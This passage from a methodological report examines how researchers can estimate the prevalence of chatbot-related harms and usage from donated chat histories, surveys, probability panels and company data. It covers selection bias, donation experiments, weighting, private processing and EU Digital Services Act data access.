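A survey can start from a clearer denominator than volunteered data. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) screened 3,270 UK adults on Prolific, matched to the population on age, gender and ethnicity, in June and July 2024. Of these, 1,166 (35.7%) used a chatbot at least weekly, and the paper analysed detailed answers from 906 of them.

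About 27% of these weekly users said they had tried to make a chatbot produce something it had refused to. Of those who used a chatbot at work, 39% had given it material they hadn't created themselves, which could contain hidden malicious instructions. The screening covered adults in general, and 35.7% of them were weekly users. About 10% of all adults (27% × 35.7%) would therefore have tried to get around a refusal, assuming that less frequent users never do.

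Grosse and Ebert call the sample representative, but respondents opted in. Weekly use has probably grown a lot since 2024. Respondents may also not recognise a health question as sensitive information.

Careless answers, which inflated rare behaviours in Pew's opt-in samples, are probably a problem here too. Of the 1,043 people who completed the main survey, 43 said they didn't use chatbots, although they had qualified by reporting weekly use. Grosse and Ebert removed them. But between 0.2% and 2.2% of the remaining respondents said they frequently shared particular kinds of sensitive data at work, and some of those answers could also be careless.

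In October 2025, OpenAI published the suicide figure mentioned earlier together with estimates for two other kinds of distress.

| Sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the share-of-users column includes only explicit signs, while the share-of-messages column also includes implicit ones.

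The share of people affected also depends on the period measured, and donated archives often cover more than a year. A weekly share of 0.15% would still be 0.15% over a year if the same people had these conversations every week, but it would rise to as much as 7.8% if different people had them each week.

OpenAI's estimates avoid donor selection, but they depend on its detection system. The company says it has to accept some false alarms to find enough real cases, but it didn't publish the system's error rates. If the system wrongly flagged one weekly user in a thousand, two thirds of the 0.15% would be false alarms. If it raised no false alarms but missed half the real cases, the true rate would be 0.3%.

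A small percentage of users can still be many people. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite a 2025 figure of more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users, so 0.15% of them would be over a million people a week.

### Should researchers quote a rate?

Each of these sources has a different denominator, and none of them is the one the agency needs, which is all adults.

| Source | What its percentages are shares of | Who or what is missing |
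|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | Each donor's ChatGPT conversations | Occasional users; people who refused to donate |
| Zhang and colleagues | Donors, or their chat sessions | The 894 survey respondents who didn't donate |
| Chu and colleagues | Chatbot replies in selected transcripts | Most role play; chats that people kept back |
| Moore and colleagues | Messages to and from 19 harmed people | Unharmed users; harmed people who didn't come forward |
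| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | Health conversations, or donors who had them | People who don't do paid online tasks |
| Grosse and Ebert | Weekly chatbot users on Prolific | Less frequent users; behaviour that people forget or hide |
| OpenAI | Weekly ChatGPT users, or messages | Other chatbots; signs that its system missed |

A rough figure may still be worth publishing. Suppose a researcher reads the flagged conversations and confirms 10 cases of harm among 767 donors, or 1.3%. If affected people are anywhere from a third as likely to three times as likely to donate as other users, the true share among similar users is between about 0.4% and 3.8%, before accounting for sampling error. For a service with 10 million such users, even the low end would be more than 40,000 people, which may be enough to justify a new safeguard.

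That range is too wide for most other purposes. It can't show whether a harm became more common from one year to the next, or which of two products is safer, unless selection worked the same way in both cases. People are likely to remember the 1.3% and forget the range. It would be more accurate to report 10 confirmed cases among 767 donors, along with the definition of harm and the period the histories cover, than to write that 1.3% of users have experienced the harm.

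Volunteered data on harms may be most useful in the way that drug safety reports are. Reports from patients and doctors can reveal an unknown side effect and help explain it, but they can't show how common it is because many people never report side effects. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that donated histories could serve a similar purpose for chatbots.

Moore and colleagues propose that companies share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers and health authorities. Companies also know how many people use their products, so they could supply both the number of cases and the number of users needed to calculate a rate, at least for harms that leave a trace in the conversation.

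## Which study designs reduce the bias at the source?

The corrections described so far start after volunteers donate their data. Researchers can also reduce bias earlier by persuading a wider range of people to donate, recruiting from a panel that already covers the population, or getting records without volunteers. They have tested persuasion in several experiments, with mostly disappointing results.

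### Appeals, help and reports

Hase and Haim (2024), in *Can We Get Rid of Bias?*, ran two experiments in Germany, one with 345 students and one with 2,039 members of an opt-in online panel. Everyone first answered a survey. The researchers then asked for data from Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube, with a lottery for vouchers as a reward. They gave randomly chosen participants one or more of the following:

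- a compulsory appointment, in person or by video, at which someone helped them request or upload their files (students only);
- a personal report comparing their media use with the German average;
- a video explaining how donations could help society with problems such as fake news (panel members only).

Among the students, 63% said they were willing to donate and 20% did. Among the panel members, 52% were willing and 12% donated. The table also shows the average bias, which is the gap between the share of donors with a trait and the share of all survey respondents with it, averaged over many traits.

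| | Donation rate with it | Donation rate without it | Average bias with it | Average bias without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help requesting files (students) | 19% | 24% | 8 points | 7 points |
| Help uploading files (students) | 16% | 24% | 12 points | 7 points |
| Personal report (students) | 21% | 19% | 8 points | 8 points |
| Personal report (panel) | 12% | 12% | 7 points | 6 points |
| Video about society (panel) | 12% | 12% | 6 points | 6 points |

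The panel results are fairly conclusive because, with about 1,000 people in each group, the experiment would probably have detected an increase of four or five points.

The results on technical help are much weaker. Hase and Haim aimed for 504 students, but only about 18 people donated in the group that got help with uploading. With so few donors, chance alone could produce an average bias of around 9 points. The help also required an appointment, which added work for students who may not have needed help. Offering it as an option to people who struggle with technology might work better.

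The survey also showed that people with strong technical skills were overrepresented among donors in the panel by 14 points and frequent Instagram users by 11, while people with strong privacy concerns were underrepresented by 10. Hase and Haim found no consistent gaps in age, gender, education or income, so weighting by those traits would have corrected little.

*Frame and Motivate* (Rodewald, Keusch and colleagues, 2025) compared two invitations among more than 2,000 German users of YouTube, Instagram or LinkedIn. Some people were invited to a web survey and learned about the data donation only later, while others read from the start that the study was about data donation. Significantly more people started the study when the invitation mentioned donation. The researchers had expected the opposite in *Can't get enough data?*, which described their plans. Neither the invitation nor appeals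 to personal or social benefits changed how many people were willing to donate or did so.

An open invitation therefore seems harmless and is fairer to participants, but it could still change who takes part. An invitation to donate chatbot histories may attract people who are proud of how they use AI, and researchers couldn't detect that from a higher number of people starting the study.

De León and colleagues wrote special invitations for people with low digital skills or little trust in science. Intention to donate rose by 6% in one group and 11% in the other, but neither increase was statistically significant.

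### A chatbot study in which almost everyone agreed

Participation can be very high. In *Trust by Context, Not by Design?*, Wildemann and Ambach (2026) built a chatbot that answers questions about Swiss ballot initiatives. After participants had asked it at least two questions, the researchers invited them to donate the conversation, without names, to help train an open-source AI model. Of the 205 people in the analysis, 188 (91.7%) agreed.

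The researchers randomly varied whether people saw a label summarising how the AI model was built and how it protected privacy, and whether they got a dashboard where they could restrict who used their data, where it was stored and for how long. The donation rate was between 90.0% and 93.3% in all four combinations. People with the dashboard felt more in control, and two thirds of them limited their data to academic research, but they weren't noticeably more likely to donate.

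Only 17 people refused, too few for the result to be strong evidence that the label and dashboard had no effect, although Wildemann and Ambach interpret it that way. Their estimate for the dashboard is compatible with anything from halving the odds of donating to quadrupling them.

The 91.7% is also a poor guide to how many people would donate real chat histories. The donation was simulated, although participants didn't know that when they decided. The conversation was a few minutes old and concerned public votes, and nobody had to export a file. About half of the participants came from LinkedIn, university networks and personal contacts. The rate excludes 79 of the 291 people who started, because they didn't finish the questionnaire after the request.

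Still, the contrast with the 27% who donated their ChatGPT histories to Sehgal and colleagues is large, which suggests that what the records contain and the work of exporting them matter more than the design of the consent page. Even here, older people were less likely to agree and better-educated people were more likely.

### Easier tasks and larger payments

There is better evidence for making the task easier. Asensio, Bosch and Roberts (2025), in *What is the best way of collecting data donations?*, asked 872 members of a Swiss probability panel for the usage records their phones already keep. Very few people sent screenshots or video recordings, but almost two thirds were willing to read the figures off the screen and type them in. Typing loses detail and allows mistakes, and the donors were still younger and more comfortable with technology than those who didn't donate. But in a chatbot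 study, typed figures could provide the time spent in a chatbot app for both people who donate their chats and people who refuse, which would be useful for weighting.

The amount of data requested can also affect how many people complete the request. *How Much Data Should I Request?* (2026) randomly assigned people to request either one year of their Facebook and Instagram data, which is the platforms' default, or their entire history. Fewer people completed the longer request. The researchers think the main reason was that platforms take longer to prepare large files, which gives people time to lose interest.

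Hase and Haim came across other obstacles while helping students. Twitter sometimes demanded a copy of an identity card, and some files expired before students could upload them. Many participants answered the survey on a phone and couldn't request or upload their data from it. A study with that limitation will tend to miss people who don't own a computer, who may use chatbots differently.

Companies could remove most of these obstacles. *Beyond Red Teaming*, from NYU's Center for Social Media & Politics, proposes that AI companies build a simple way for users to donate their conversations to research. It argues that lower barriers produce better samples, and that more people will give a Twitter username than download their YouTube history. This judgement is based on experience with social media, not on an experiment.

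Higher payments also generally lead more people to share their data, according to *Linking surveys and digital trace data*, which covers Facebook, Twitter, Spotify and health app data. Hase and Haim consider payment the only design choice that has reliably raised participation so far, but note that its effect on bias is unclear.

Suppose 20% of chatbot users discuss their mental health with a chatbot. Without a bonus, 12% of this group donate their histories, compared with 6% of other users. The table shows how different responses to a bonus would change the result.

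| Effect of the bonus | Donation rate, people who discuss their mental health | Donation rate, others | Donors who discuss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 12% | 6% | 33% |
| Doubles both rates | 24% | 12% | 33% |
| Adds 10 points to both rates | 22% | 16% | 26% |
| Attracts mostly people who discuss it | 30% | 8% | 48% |

The bonus raises participation in each of the last three rows, but it brings the estimate closer to 20% in only one of them. The last row could happen if people who rely on a chatbot for support tend to have less money. Researchers who can afford a bonus should therefore give it to a random part of the sample, which also lets them estimate the selection, as Bailey's method does.

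### Recruiting inside a probability panel

A probability panel solves part of the problem because the organisers know whom they invited and already hold survey answers from its members. For *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (May 2025), Pew Research Center bought a month of browsing data from members of such a panel who had installed an app that records their browsing. The polling company Ipsos recruits the panel by writing to random US addresses.

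| Stage | People left |
|---|---|
| Answered a Pew survey of the tracked members in November 2023 | 1,254 |
| Still in the tracking panel in March 2025 | 1,102 |
| Allowed Ipsos to pass on their individual browsing data | 992 |
| Active in the tracking panel during March 2025 | 900 |

The final group is 72% of the first, a far higher share than in a typical donation study. But the 1,254 people had already accepted an invitation to the panel and agreed to install the app, so the table leaves out the largest losses.

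Pew Research Center started with a weight from Ipsos that reflected each of the 900 people's chance of joining the panel and being selected for the study. Pew then calibrated these weights to population benchmarks and trimmed the highest and lowest 1%.

Weighting can't correct for the absence of people the design excluded. Ipsos provides devices and internet access to panel members who had none, but it doesn't invite them to join the tracking panel. They probably use AI less, so excluding them would push the estimates up slightly. Dropping the 92 consenting members who were inactive in March could have a similar effect. If they really didn't go online, about 12% of all 992 consenting members visited an AI tool's website, compared with 13% of the 900 who were active.

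That 13% is Pew's estimate of the share of people who visited the website of a chatbot, image generator or similar tool in March 2025. Among people aged 18 to 29, it was 20%. In a Pew survey from August 2024, a third of adults said they had ever used a chatbot.

These figures aren't directly comparable, because many people who have tried a chatbot don't use one every month. But the 13% also understates monthly use, because the data don't include apps or devices without the tracker, such as most work computers. Pew could have separated the causes by asking the same 900 people at the end of March whether they had used a chatbot that month. A large gap between their answers and their logs would have pointed to missing records, and a gap between their answers and those in a larger survey would have pointed to selection.

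Probability panels are expensive, and few have enough tracked members to study small groups. A cheaper option is to add volunteers to a random sample, as in the GESIS Panel.dbd. According to GESIS's *Call for Research Proposals*, about half of the panel's roughly 7,000 survey participants came from probability samples, and the rest responded to advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. About 700 of the participants also let GESIS track their browsing, including the content of the pages they visit.

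Both halves answer the same questions, so researchers can use the random half to weight the volunteers, or drop the volunteers when the two disagree. Answers to the panel's ChatGPT question showed that the two halves can differ a lot in AI use. GESIS also let academics propose up to five minutes of their own questions for 2026 free of charge, and they can link the answers to the tracked browsing. However, only about one in ten participants is tracked. Even if half of those came from the probability samples, that would be about 350 people, all of whom had also agreed to be tracked.

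### Asking questions before asking for data

Researchers who can't use such a panel can still collect the data they need to correct their estimates. The most important step is to survey everyone before asking for a donation, so that researchers have the same information about donors and refusers. Hase and Haim found the gaps in technical skills and privacy concerns only because they did this.

Existing records can serve the same purpose. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal and colleagues asked earlier ChatGPT donors for their Prolific histories. They already had everyone's chat logs, so they could compare donors who agreed with those who didn't. Of those who shared their histories, 63.8% had used ChatGPT for more than a year, compared with 58.8% of those who didn't, a difference small enough to be chance.

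A survey for a study of chatbot histories should probably cover:

- how often people use chatbots, and which ones;
- whether they have discussed the topic of the study with a chatbot in the past year;
- how comfortable they are with technology, and how worried they are about privacy;
- how much they trust researchers and AI companies;
- age, sex and education.

If the survey comes before the donation request, people who say they talk to a chatbot about their depression may become more reluctant to donate. Placing that question among several about other uses, such as cooking or homework, would make the study's focus less obvious. The researcher also has to keep a code linking each survey to its donated file, which some of the studies described earlier didn't do.

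People who refuse at first can still provide information later. In the experiment by de León and colleagues, 28% of them agreed to a later contact after the researchers replied to their concerns. Researchers could then use a short second survey to ask them why they refused and whether their chats contain something they would rather not share.

This survey covers only people who joined the study. Asking a reference sample the same questions can show how those people differ from the population. The sample doesn't have to be large. In the earlier example of weighting by frequency of use, a sample of 500 chatbot users would measure the share of daily users to within about four points. An error of four points would change the final estimate of 20% by only 1.2 points, because the rates for daily and other users differ by 30 points.

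Finding 500 chatbot users requires interviewing about 1,000 adults, since roughly half of adults use chatbots. The extra interviews cost money, but they are probably worth it to avoid the error from borrowing a benchmark with different wording. In the same example, the Pew and Ipsos figures for daily use led to estimates ten points apart.

### Processing the data on the donor's device

If people refuse to donate their chats because they are private, a researcher could collect less text. A program on the donor's own computer can remove names, pick out relevant records, or label the conversations and send only the totals. These options protect privacy to very different degrees.

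Roy Chowdhury and Garimella removed direct identifiers in the participant's browser, but the rest of the text went to university storage and, for labelling, to the systems of AI companies whose terms prohibit training on it. For *The Rise of AI Companions*, participants used a browser extension to assemble their Character.AI logs on their own computers, then uploaded the file. Researchers in both studies could still read the conversations.

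*AI-Wrapped* (Fang, Karny and colleagues, 2026) also processed data off the donor's device, but the researchers kept less of it. People uploaded their ChatGPT or Claude histories and could delete any part of them. Software replaced names, places and contact details, and an OpenAI model then analysed the messages under an agreement that OpenAI would not store them. The researchers kept only the analysis. In return for their data, each participant got an entertaining report on their year with AI, modelled on Spotify's annual summaries.

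Between December 2025 and February 2026, 82 US adults contributed 48,495 conversations. They were still an unusual group, with 61% men, 72% under 35 and 67% holding at least a bachelor's degree. They averaged 591 conversations each in 2025. A report about a person's own habits probably appeals most to people who have many conversations to look back on. Some participants also worried that others would judge them, and removing names doesn't fully address that.

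If a study keeps only its analysis of the conversations, nobody can check that analysis later. Fang and colleagues report that 73.2% of participants showed signs of relying too much on AI. But they instructed the model to find three "red flags" for every participant, so someone with healthy habits would also have received three. Because the conversations were deleted, researchers can't relabel them under a stricter definition.

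Analyzing the data entirely on the device would be more private, but according to *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025), this allows only smaller, weaker AI models and may slow the device down. The paper proposes sending the data to a sealed part of a server that even its operator can't see into. Only totals leave it, with random noise added so that they reveal almost nothing about any one person.

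For studying self-selection, such a system would need each person's survey answers or weight as well as their chats, since researchers can't reweight a total once it has been computed. Noise that typically changes a count by five people would hardly affect a count of 400 but would make a count of six useless, so it would be a problem for studying rare harms.

None of these studies randomly assigned people to private processing or an ordinary upload, so we don't know how many people who refuse to upload their files would agree to private processing. A researcher could test this by offering refusers a second option, in which a program on their device reports only a few numbers, such as how many conversations they had and how many concerned health. Even if few accepted, their numbers would give some idea of how refusers' records differ from donors'.

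### Records without volunteers

A random sample of accounts would avoid donor selection completely, since nobody would have to agree to take part. Only the company or a regulator can arrange that. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on large online services, may give researchers a way to get such a sample.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) gives January 2027 as the compliance deadline, so researchers can't yet use the new rights for ChatGPT.

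Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, describe two kinds of data access under the DSA. Article 40(4) lets researchers whom regulators have vetted request data to study "systemic risks", which include harm to public health, minors and mental well-being. Article 40(12) gives a wider group access to data that is public on the service, but this is of little use here because most conversations are private. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is already using Article 40(4) to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

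A vetted researcher could ask OpenAI for a random sample of accounts and the share of them that show signs of a particular harm. A donation study can't realistically recruit the 24,000 or so people needed to measure a rare harm, but OpenAI could easily draw a sample of that size.

But it isn't clear that the law covers ordinary conversations. The designation rests on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function, and someone who talks to ChatGPT about a breakup may never trigger a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but the Commission hasn't decided this. OpenAI could also object that conversations are too sensitive to share, which might leave researchers with totals rather than the conversations themselves.

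Like donated archives, even a perfect sample of EU accounts would miss use of other chatbots and use without logging in, and it wouldn't include people's reports of their own mood or health. The US health agency would also have to assume that Americans use ChatGPT the way Europeans do.

Companies can also cooperate voluntarily. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration* describes how OpenAI combined an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions with surveys of users. The analysis didn't need volunteers, but the surveys did, so self-selection can again bias the measured link between people's feelings and their conversations. The company also decides which questions outsiders can ask and whether to continue the collaboration.

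Even without access to conversations, researchers could ask for much less sensitive data, such as how many days a month accounts in a random sample are active. They could then weight donors by the activity in the donors' logs instead of relying on how often people say they use ChatGPT.
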